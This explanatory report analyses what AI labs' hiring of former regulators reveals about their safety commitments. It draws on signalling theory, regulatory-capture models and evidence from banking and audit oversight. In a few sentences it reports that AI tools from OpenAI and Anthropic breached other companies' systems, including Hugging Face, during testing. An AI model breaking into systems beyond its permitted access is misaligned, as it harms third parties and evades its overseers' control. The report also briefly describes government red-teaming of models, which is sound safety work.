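# What hiring former regulators signals about a technology firm's safety commitments

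## What is the revolving door, and who counts as a regulator of AI?

Technology firms often recruit people who used to write, test against or enforce the rules for their industry. Economists and political scientists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of people, in either direction, between government bodies and the firms those bodies oversee. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In a typical case, one of these labs announces that an official who tested AI models for a government is joining its safety team, and cites the official's expertise and its own commitment to careful development. Legislators, investors and customers then have to decide whether to trust the lab more, trust the government's next test report less, or do neither.

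People were suspicious of such moves long before AI. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to win control of the agencies that police them. This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. An overview of the research by the business school Chicago Booth gives nuclear power in Japan as an example. Critics there suggest that regulators, some of whom were offered lucrative industry jobs, gave the industry too much say over safety rules before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. The overview adds that such anecdotes do not prove that regulators neglected their duties.

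People also move from industry into government. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its US equivalent hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024. These moves raise concerns about recruits' existing loyalties and shareholdings. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same person may well move in both directions. Some UK AISI staff who turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages describe their government work as a "tour of duty", which implies that the work is temporary.

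In ordinary industries, companies commonly have former government officials as directors and executives, though the hiring is less targeted than critics tend to imply. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, counted 495 people with government experience among the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies, and found that 298 of the 500 firms had hired at least one. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the sector they worked on in government. The count excludes employees below executive level, where a lab would probably place a former model tester.

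"Former regulator" covers people who did very different work. Enforcers opened investigations, demanded documents, and could fine a firm or take it to court. Technical testers probed products and reported what they found. AI labs can use the testers' skills most directly, since breaking a model's safeguards takes the same knowledge in government as in a lab. Policy-makers and politicians drafted the rules or voted on them, and they mostly bring a new employer useful contacts and knowledge of how ministries and legislatures reach decisions.

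Former defence and intelligence officials may never have regulated anybody, and a lab might want them for their knowledge of hostile states or for help selling to the government. Strictly speaking, they are not former regulators, but intelligence work and AI oversight now overlap. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and in the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) now decides which AI models warrant special government testing.

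### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

The US body closest to a frontier AI regulator is a testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, but it does not regulate. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By late October 2026, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). CAISI is still the most convenient label for the centre under all three names.

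CAISI relies on AI labs' permission to test their models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, setting out his plans for the centre in 2025. He wanted a place that could tell people whether a model was safe, but said "we're not going to regulate it". The official remit, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also makes the centre industry's main point of contact in government and tasks it with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad. Unlike most bank examiners, its staff therefore work partly on the industry's behalf while still in government.

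The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

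A separate US testing scheme runs through the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified assessment of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch an error. The government then asks participating developers, who are again volunteers, for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that officials settled the details in August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A month later, the White House still had not released the text, CBS News' *White House framework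 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. In September, Trump also asked the leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and police themselves, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

UK AISI has more money and more staff, roughly 100 people, but no more legal power. It depends on companies for access, and they do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. The access can still be extensive. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises a round of voluntary testing in 2025 in which OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without the usual refusals, along with the reasoning of its safety monitors. The testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In the same period, CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and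 OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI had no legal duty to provide this access and could have withdrawn it without legal penalty.

The European Union has gone further by having its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet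 Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

It is hard to say yet how readily the AI Office will use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), a lawyer who represents model providers and found the office "very cooperative" until then. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's breaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, while the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc,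 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The legal ground is uncertain because the Act exempts research, the breaches happened during testing, and the lawyers in Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*) dispute whether it applies. The Commission may answer that the labs failed to assess risks during internal research.

US states hold the remaining enforcement powers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, whose duties were to begin in 2027. State attorneys general can also use ordinary consumer protection law against companies that mislead the public, including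 about safety. The Trump administration opposes much of this. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

Many of the "former regulators" whom AI labs might hire never had the power to fine a lab or stop a release. This includes anyone who comes from CAISI or UK AISI, and anyone who left the EU AI Office before August 2026.

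This limits how far studies of banking or auditing apply to AI, because the officials in those studies could usually do a firm real harm. A bank supervisor who wants a job at a bank can go easy on a penalty, but a model tester can't impose penalties and could only offer favours such as spending less time attacking a model, writing a milder report, or keeping a finding private. These would be hard to detect because the agencies already keep so much of this work to themselves. An agency that can test only by invitation also has reason to stay on good terms with every lab, even if none of its staff wants to work for one.

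### What a safety commitment is, and how to check one

A safety commitment is a firm's promise to limit the risks of its products, such as by testing a model before release or withholding it if its risk exceeds a set level. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. UK AISI tested the model and published findings six days later, which gave outsiders evidence from a source other than the company.

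A lab's claim that it takes safety seriously is too vague to be proved false. A promise is easier to check if it names a test, a threshold and what the lab will do if a model crosses that threshold. But the lab usually runs the test itself, so the first thing to look for is a measurement that the lab does not control. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Its makers keep the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reported that even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it still answered in most cases.

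A bad result of that sort does not show that a particular lab broke a promise. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a gap alone is weak evidence of how one lab compares with another. How fast the lab repairs it, and whether it delays a release to do so, is better evidence. A lab's conduct after an accident is also informative, but outsiders depend heavily on disclosure to learn about it. OpenAI itself announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 recounts. The AI Office's power to demand documents should help, as should the confidential channel it has opened for whistleblowers, though neither gives the public much information directly.

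A new hire is weaker evidence than any of this, because it shows who works at the lab but not what the lab does. Hiring a former regulator might have three effects. It might improve compliance, because someone who knows the rules and the ways products fail can help the firm meet its obligations. Researchers call this the expertise hypothesis. It might make investors, customers or officials more likely to believe the lab's promises, whether or not its conduct has changed. It might also soften enforcement, either because former colleagues treat the lab gently or because officials still in post hope for similar jobs. In the bluntest version of this last claim, the quid pro quo hypothesis, the job is a reward for favourable treatment or an inducement to give it.

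All three could be true of the same hire, and the obvious evidence often doesn't show which are. If a firm receives fewer fines after it recruits a former regulator, it may be breaking fewer rules, or the agency may have stopped looking as hard. The firm may also have been more careful than its rivals all along. In that case the hire changed nothing, and a difference that already existed is mistaken for its result, which is called a selection effect. CAISI and UK AISI don't issue fines, so anyone who wants to tell the claims apart for an AI lab has to look at what the lab tests, publishes and holds back before and after the recruit arrives.

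## When does hiring an official reveal anything about a firm's intentions?

A lab knows much better than outsiders how much revenue it would give up to keep a dangerous model off the market. Economists call this kind of hidden quality a firm's "type". In the simplest case, there are only two types. A committed firm would hold back an unsafe product even if it lost significant revenue by doing so, and an uncommitted firm would not. Both would describe themselves as committed, so an outsider has to look for something a committed firm does that an uncommitted firm would not find worth copying.

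The standard theory comes from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which asks what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when it can't observe ability before hiring. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers do it. The employer is then right to believe that educated workers are more productive, even though education doesn't raise anyone's output in the example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would sort the workers equally well.

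If education cost both groups the same, both would face the same choice wherever the employer set the threshold, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence therefore calls it a "critical assumption" that signalling costs fall as ability rises. Similarly, a technology firm's action is a costly signal of commitment only if it costs an uncommitted firm more than a committed one, since an action that costs both the same shows only that the firm has money.

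Spence also points out that an action can be evidence of one quality but not of another. A lab that expects strict regulation or wants government contracts gains more from hiring a former official than a lab that does neither. The hire may therefore be good evidence of what the lab expects from government but no evidence about safety.

### Pay, press releases and powers

A lab pays a former official roughly the same salary whether or not it is committed to safety, and a press release about the hire costs next to nothing. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI companies' statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. They would do so only if the companies that made them reliably behaved better. One of Rosenstock's tests is "fakeability", or how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for.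 A lab can easily announce a safety hire and then ignore the person's advice.

An ordinary hire may still reveal something about a lab's intentions, because the official has a reputation to lose and may refuse to work for a careless lab or demand more money to do so. An uncommitted lab would then have to pay more than a committed one, as Spence's theory requires of an informative signal. But recruits learn most about a lab's habits after they join, so their decision to stay or resign a year later is probably more informative than their decision to accept the job.

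Giving the official real powers changes the costs much more. In an invented example, being seen as committed to safety is worth $50 million a year to any lab, and a former official costs $2 million, so committed and uncommitted labs both hire one. If the official can also veto releases, and over a year blocks one that would have earned $80 million, the uncommitted lab loses $82 million to gain $50 million, so it would not grant the veto. The committed lab would usually have held back the same product anyway, so the veto costs it only the occasional mistaken halt. If those halts cost $10 million a year, it still gains $38 million.

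A veto, or at least a vote on releases, works like this only if the official can use it. An official who relies on the product team for test results will seldom have grounds to object, so independent staff matter. A right to publish dissent lets the official tell outsiders if the lab breaks its promises. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish costs that are built in from the start from the costs of going back on a public commitment, which they call "tying hands". A signing bonus is spent whatever the lab does later. Keeping a public promise to let the official stop a release does the lab little harm, but breaking it may do a lot if outsiders find out.

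All these powers lose their value if the lab can quietly withdraw them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for governments: how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest warn that a country's leaders can be replaced or change their minds, so an honest signal today may be a poor guide to later conduct. They add that a penalty large enough to deter a country now may not deter it once it has far more to gain. Both problems apply to labs. A lab may get a new chief executive or new investors. It may also respect a veto over a minor product but override one over a model worth billions.

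Patell and Guest propose removing the option altogether where possible, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee". A lab could come close by requiring the official's approval in its governing documents and letting only an outside body dismiss the official, though owners can often amend those documents. An easier way for an uncommitted lab to avoid constraint is to give a strong veto to someone it expects never to use it. Outsiders should therefore look at the official's formal power, whether anyone has ever used it, and the official's record and terms of employment.

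### A worked example with invented numbers

Few real actions separate firms as cleanly as Spence's example does. Some committed firms will refuse to grant a veto because they fear losing ground to rivals, and a few uncommitted firms will grant one by miscalculation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, also applies to these mixed cases.

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose 40 out of 100 firms are committed to safety, so an outsider starts by giving any one firm a 40% chance of being committed. If 60% of committed firms and 50% of uncommitted firms make an ordinary policy hire, then 24 committed firms and 30 uncommitted firms do so. When the outsider sees a firm make such a hire, the chance that it is committed is 24 out of 54, or about 44%, which is only about four percentage points higher than before.

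Now suppose a firm gives the former regulator it hires the power to halt a release. If 30% of the 40 committed firms and 5% of the 60 uncommitted firms do this, 12 committed firms and 3 uncommitted ones make such an appointment. The chance that a firm making one is committed is therefore 12 out of 15, or 80%.

| Invented figures for 100 firms | Ordinary policy hire | Hire with power to halt a release |
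|---|---|---|
| Committed firms that make the hire | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Uncommitted firms that make the hire | 30 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Chance that a firm with the hire is committed | 44% | 80% |
| Chance that a firm without the hire is committed | 35% | 33% |

The difference comes from the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.2 for the ordinary hire and 6 for the appointment with power to halt a release. Rarity alone has no effect. If committed firms made some unusual appointment with probability 0.06 and uncommitted firms with probability 0.05, the ratio would still be 1.2 and the answer still 44%. It would take ten ordinary hires to match one appointment with power to halt a release, and only if each hire were independent evidence. They rarely would be, because a lab building a large policy team makes all its hires for much the same reasons.

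The bottom row of the table shows that a lab's failure to grant a veto is only weak evidence against its commitment to safety. It lowers the outsider's belief from 40% to 33%, because most committed firms in the example don't grant one. Rosenstock observes that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success, and a careful lab might reasonably decide that granting a veto would put it at too great a disadvantage.

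Signals can also become less informative over time. If customers and legislators begin to reward firms for appointing officials with vetoes, uncommitted firms will look for ways to appoint officials whose vetoes have no real force. If 12 of the 60 uncommitted firms managed this instead of 3, the chance that a firm with such an appointment is committed would fall from 80% to 50%.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI labs, and doing so would be hard. The employer in Spence's model hires repeatedly, sees how each worker turns out and corrects its beliefs. But there are only a few frontier labs, and releases that would test their commitment are rare. Rosenstock adds that AI tasks are often so complex that outsiders struggle to judge whether a commitment is credible. Rosenstock also suggests paying more attention to what companies reveal in the ordinary course of business. For a new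 hire, that would include the size of the person's team, whom the person reports to, and whether release dates ever slip after the person objects.

A lab also cannot count on being believed when it makes a real sacrifice to show its intentions. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three controlled experiments based on a theory from international politics. Players randomly assigned a strong resolve were more likely to pay a cost up front to show it, as the theory predicts, but the players who received the signal did not give way as the senders expected. These experiments were about conflict, so they may be a poor guide to how customers or legislators would respond to a lab.

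### Who is watching

Different audiences may draw different conclusions from the announcement of a hire. Investors may see a firm that is preparing for new rules, or one with a better chance of winning government contracts. Customers may assume somebody competent now checks the product. Some of the public will find a former government tester reassuring, while others will suspect the firm has bought influence. Legislators gain a contact who understands their work, although they may come to treat that person's advice as lobbying. Officials still in office learn that they could later take a similar job.

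A lab can set off all these reactions unintentionally by filling an ordinary vacancy in its policy team. A second signal can strengthen or undo the first. A lab that recruits a model tester and then lobbies against mandatory testing gives legislators conflicting evidence, and the lobbying is probably the better guide to what it wants.

The hire is also less informative about safety because it has several audiences. An uncommitted lab gets the same contracts, contacts and favourable press coverage as a committed one, so it has reason to hire former officials whatever it thinks about risk. This is why the invented example put the uncommitted firms' probability of an ordinary policy hire as high as 0.5.

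### What serving officials might learn

Critics of the revolving door worry most about the officials who remain in government. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a mathematical model of what those officials could learn from a colleague's new job. In the model, a firm repeatedly seeks approval for new products. Each time, a different official checks whether the product is dangerous and reports to a policymaker, who approves it unless the official produces evidence of danger. The official can't invent evidence but can sometimes hide it, though doing so leaves the official worse off in some way. The official then leaves the agency, and the firm may offer them a job.

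If this happened only once, the official would report honestly. By the time the firm makes an offer, it already has the official's decision, so it has no reason to pay more than other employers would. The official can foresee this and gains nothing by hiding evidence.

A firm that expects to deal with the agency for years has a reason to pay extra to officials who reported no danger, because the next official can then see that leniency is rewarded. If the firm fails to pay, later officials stop trusting it and report everything they find. The firm therefore keeps its unwritten promise to an official who can no longer help it, because it would lose future approvals if it broke the promise.

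The model also gives the largest premium that officials would believe in:

Maximum premium = δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

G is the product's value to the firm, q is the chance that the product is dangerous, and η is the chance that the official can't hide the evidence. The firm's patience, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next round compared with this one. For one graph, De Chiara and Schwarz set G at 20, q at 0.5, η at 0.8 and the official's cost of hiding evidence at 0.5. A patient firm with δ at 0.9 can then credibly promise a premium of about 2.8, several times what the official needs to hide the evidence. An impatient firm with δ at 0.1 can promise only about 0.2, so the official stays honest. The official becomes willing to hide evidence when δ reaches about 0.23.

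A secret bribe doesn't work in the model, because later officials can't see whether the firm paid it. The firm would lose nothing by cheating, so no official would trust the offer. A job is public, and the firm can always tell a court that it wanted the person's skills. Officials can also learn what the industry rewards by watching their former colleagues, so nobody has to strike an explicit deal, and investigators may find no agreement to expose.

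The publicity that might reassure a lab's customers could therefore encourage the officials who test the lab to be lenient, depending on whom it rewards. The firm in the model will also hire honest officials, because they understand the industry, but it pays only lenient ones more than the ordinary wage. A lab that gave its best jobs to testers who had published damaging findings would instead encourage serving officials to be strict. Outsiders who know about the hire but not the pay, or the person's record in government, can't tell which behavior the lab is rewarding.

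For this reason, De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a rule that lets officials join the industry only if they have reported evidence of danger. This keeps some of the benefit of moving expertise into firms while removing the reward for silence. They acknowledge that if a firm's own actions affect how safe its product is, the firm might invest too little in safety, because it can hire only officials who find problems. AI labs largely control the safety of their models, so this drawback would be serious for them.

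The model only partly fits AI oversight. CAISI and UK AISI can't block a release, so a lenient report from one of their testers is worth less to a lab than an approval is to the firm in the model. The EU AI Office fits better now that it can restrict an AI model's access to the market. Labs also release new models often, which gives them the repeated dealings that the mechanism requires. It is harder to judge whether labs are patient enough, because a lab racing its rivals may care much more about its current release than about how testers treat it in three years.

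### Why the prospect of a job might help

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, summarises the critics' view that officials who want an industry job may signal their interest by acting leniently. But *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) shows that the hope of being hired also gives officials a reason to learn how the industry works, which can improve regulation. They may then regulate more aggressively to demonstrate their skill. An AI tester who wants to impress a lab's security team, for example, has an obvious way to do so by breaking its model's safeguards.

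The disagreement is largely about whether firms pay for skill or for favours, since ambitious officials will try to look skilled in the first case and friendly in the second. Che goes further and argues that even collusion can have benefits. An official who hopes to make a private deal with a firm has a reason to monitor it harder, because doing so makes it more likely that he will have something to bargain with. Such deals sometimes fall through, and the government then benefits from the extra monitoring.

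Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, considers a different problem, how to persuade regulated utilities to invest. A company that builds a costly plant depends on future regulators to let it charge prices that will pay for it. Salant finds that incentives to invest are weakest when managers and regulators all leave office at the same time, because neither side then has much reason to honour an understanding. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs in the industry can keep both sides cooperating, provided each responds to the other's past behaviour. A comparable investment for an AI lab might be secure facilities where government testers can examine its unreleased models. But labs already have strong commercial reasons to invest in more capable models, so this argument supports the revolving door in AI only if such hiring encourages investment in safety specifically.

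These models treat the future job as a salary or a general career prospect. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, considers pay that includes a stake in the firm. The prospect of the job then resembles a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy an asset at a fixed price but doesn't require the purchase if the asset turns out to be worth less. For an official who would give up a government pay package worth K for a share α of a firm worth V, the job is worth αV − K, or nothing if that figure is negative.

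In Charles-Cadogan's illustrative example, favourable regulation that raises the firm's value by 16% increases an official's gain from joining it by 40%. The firm is initially worth 1 (V), the official would receive a 5% share, and staying in government is worth 0.03 (K), so the gain from moving rises from 0.02 to 0.028. The official also benefits from volatility, because a big success makes the job more valuable and a failure means only a missed opportunity, and so has a reason to tolerate risk. As regulation becomes more favourable in the example, the firm's debts rise from 55% to about 62% of its value, and the firm moves into what Charles-Cadogan labels a "crash-risk window".

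Charles-Cadogan chose the paper's numbers to show how the mechanism works and did not fit them to data on real officials. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) provides the best outside support. It reports that US federal staff cluster just below the salary at which restrictions on later jobs begin, and that those who do so pursue fewer enforcement actions. This supports the idea that officials value the option of leaving, but it doesn't test the model's claims about volatility and debt. The model's focus on debt also suits banks better than AI labs. Its point about equity applies more easily to labs, because an official who expects to receive shares in a lab has a financial interest in its valuation before joining.

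### How the two main explanations differ in practice

Shive and Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that financial firms' share prices tended to rise when the firms announced that they had hired former regulators. Investors would welcome either favours or expertise, so share prices can't distinguish the quid pro quo hypothesis from the expertise hypothesis, which some researchers call "regulatory schooling".

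The two hypotheses do differ on the timing of job moves, among other things that outsiders could check. Strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable to firms, so under the expertise hypothesis more officials should leave for industry when enforcement is intense. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, strict officials have done nothing to earn a reward, so departures should not rise with enforcement. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared US states and found that more people left banking regulation during periods of intense enforcement, which fits the expertise hypothesis better.

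The table adds several other predictions that follow from the logic of each hypothesis.

| What to check | Expertise hypothesis | Quid pro quo hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The official's work before leaving | Skilled and often tough on every firm | Gentler on the future employer than on its rivals |
| Who gets the best offers | Officials with the strongest technical record | Officials who did the firm favours, or who still have influence at the agency |
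| The person's new role | Testing or compliance, with access to products | Contact with the old agency, or few real duties |
| The firm's conduct after the hire | Fewer violations and faster repairs | Little change |
| The agency's conduct after the hire | Same treatment for the same behaviour | Softer treatment, if the firm hired the person to obtain it |

A firm that uses jobs purely to reward officials for earlier favours may get nothing further from the agency once they have left. A study that looked only at enforcement after the hire would then find no change and could wrongly clear the firm.

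Tough enforcement isn't conclusive evidence of expertise either. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) describes a third possibility, in which officials build up "bureaucratic capital", the knowledge and contacts that help firms cope with complicated rules. Such officials have a reason to make the rules more complicated, since firms will then need them more. They may look active and strict while serving their own interests. To tell them apart from officials who are good at the job, researchers would have to check whether the extra rules improved safety.

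For AI, the most useful comparison would be between a tester's reports on the lab that later hired them and their reports on its rivals. If the labs had similar flaws, a tester who was lenient toward one would stand out. But labs give testers different levels of access, and much of what testers find stays private, so at present only the agencies could make that comparison properly.

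## Do firms comply better after hiring a former regulator?

If firms hire former regulators for their expertise, they should break fewer rules afterwards. Paul Atkins made roughly this argument in 2005 as a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US listed companies and financial markets. *Individual Lawyers, the SEC Revolving Door, and Comment Letters* (Shen and Tan, 2018) quotes him as saying that people with regulatory backgrounds "become good proselytes for lawful behavior".

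Researchers can rarely test directly whether firms comply better after hiring a former regulator, because most violations come to light only when an agency looks for them. They have mostly relied on indirect measures, such as changes in share prices, corrections to published accounts and inspection results. Each of these can improve without any change in the firm's conduct.

### Banks and financial risk

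The broadest evidence comes from *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster's study of US financial firms from 2001 to 2015. They looked for executives and directors who had worked at any of six regulators. Three were prudential regulators, which mainly monitor how much risk a bank takes: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The other three, including the SEC, mainly police conduct in markets. Of the 994 listed firms in the sample, 31% had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm grew by 24% over the period.

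Shive and Forster began with an event study, which compares an outcome just before and just after an event. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator, and by 0.8% when the recruit became a director or one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no average rise, so investors apparently valued something particular to former regulators. For a firm worth $10 billion, a 0.6% rise is $60 million, far more than most executives earn, even with the salary premium that Shive and Forster found for these recruits.

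They then examined whether the firms became less risky. Their main measure was idiosyncratic volatility, which is how much a share price moves for reasons specific to the firm rather than to the whole market. In the quarter after the hire, it was lower by about 7.5% of its mean, after they allowed for other influences such as recent regulatory actions. If firm-specific factors typically moved a firm's shares by 2% a day, this would reduce that to about 1.85%. The firms also reduced their debt relative to their size, and some cut their dividends, which leaves more money in the bank to absorb losses. Chief risk officers and board-level risk committees were also more common at firms that had a former regulator.

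These results did not appear when firms hired executives with no regulatory experience, or former regulators from an agency that did not oversee them. Risk also did not fall when a firm's chief executive was elected as a Class A director of a Federal Reserve Bank, a part-time seat that represents member banks. In that case, the firm gained some regulatory experience without deciding to hire anyone.

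Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the agency has told them to. They regard this as support for the expertise hypothesis. On their account, though, the recruit deserves less credit than Atkins gave, because the firm may have decided to become safer before the hire. The speed of the change also suggests this, since a new executive can't do much to rebuild a bank's risk management in three months. The Class A comparison doesn't resolve the question, because a chief executive who attends a Reserve Bank's board meetings probably learns much less about supervision than an examiner does over several years.

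How strongly this indicates compliance depends on the rules. Prudential rules exist largely to limit risk, so a bank that borrows less is broadly serving their purpose, and most of Shive and Forster's results were stronger for recruits from prudential regulators. Volatility is much weaker evidence of whether a bank treats its customers lawfully. A bank could mis-sell mortgages for years without its share price moving unusually. Volatility might also fall because investors expect the agency to be gentler, in which case the steadier share price would reflect worse supervision.

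Shive and Forster found little evidence that regulators treated firms more gently, through fewer actions or lower fines, in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public actions, so they conclude only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant". Shen and Tan interpret the same results as some evidence of lower fines, with weak or no evidence on other measures.

Financial risk would be an even poorer guide for an AI lab. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans fail, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people with no stake in the lab.

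### Auditors and their inspectors

Auditing allows a closer look at the quality of a firm's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a selection of each large audit firm's work on listed companies. It records a deficiency when, for example, the auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinion of a client's accounts. Large firms began hiring PCAOB staff in significant numbers after a run of weak inspection reports in the early 2010s, according to Steve Maex in George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?*

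Maex and two co-authors tested whether those recruits led to better audits. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024), in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, used several measures because no single one captures audit quality:

- Restatements, in which a client corrects accounts it has already published. These suggest that the auditor missed a serious error.
- Discretionary accruals, the part of the gap between reported profit and cash flow that depends on managers' judgement. Large ones can be a sign that managers have flattered the figures.
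- The accuracy of the auditor's opinion on the client's internal controls.
- Audit fees, which tend to rise when auditors do more work, although a firm with a better reputation can also charge more for the same work.

Clients of firms that had hired more PCAOB staff issued fewer restatements. The other measures improved only for clients that were more likely than most to misstate their accounts. Krishnan and colleagues call these results "some evidence" of a benefit, which seems as strong a claim as this kind of association supports.

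The researchers' explanation is that inspectors see how many different firms carry out audits, while a typical partner spends a whole career with one firm's methods and a handful of clients. Practitioners told the researchers that inspectors learn what works and what doesn't. A former inspector can then help a firm identify its riskiest clients and move staff and time towards them, which would explain why most of the gains appeared among those clients. An AI lab might benefit similarly from hiring someone who has tested several companies' models, since labs rarely see how their rivals' safeguards fail.

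Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022) found less favourable results in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*. They also found that firms with more deficiencies hired more PCAOB staff, and that firms which hired more of them had fewer deficiencies in later inspections. But they found no significant link between the number of recruits and better audits. They suggest that former inspectors know how to perform and document an audit to satisfy a PCAOB reviewer, which doesn't necessarily make the client's accounts more reliable.

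UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes an earlier version of that study. The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to identify 104 people who had moved from inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB to senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms, and collected data on 2,361 inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months than a firm with about 9. Firms typically hired only one in such a period, so one more roughly doubled the number.

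The researchers also considered whether the recruits had just brought confidential information about upcoming inspections. They reasoned that such information would help immediately but soon become outdated, while training colleagues would take time. The improvement appeared in the year after the hire, which fits training better. They also looked at recruits from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules but doesn't inspect audits. Firms did not hire more of these people after bad inspections, and hiring them was not linked to better inspection results. Whatever the former inspectors contributed was therefore specific to the PCAOB.

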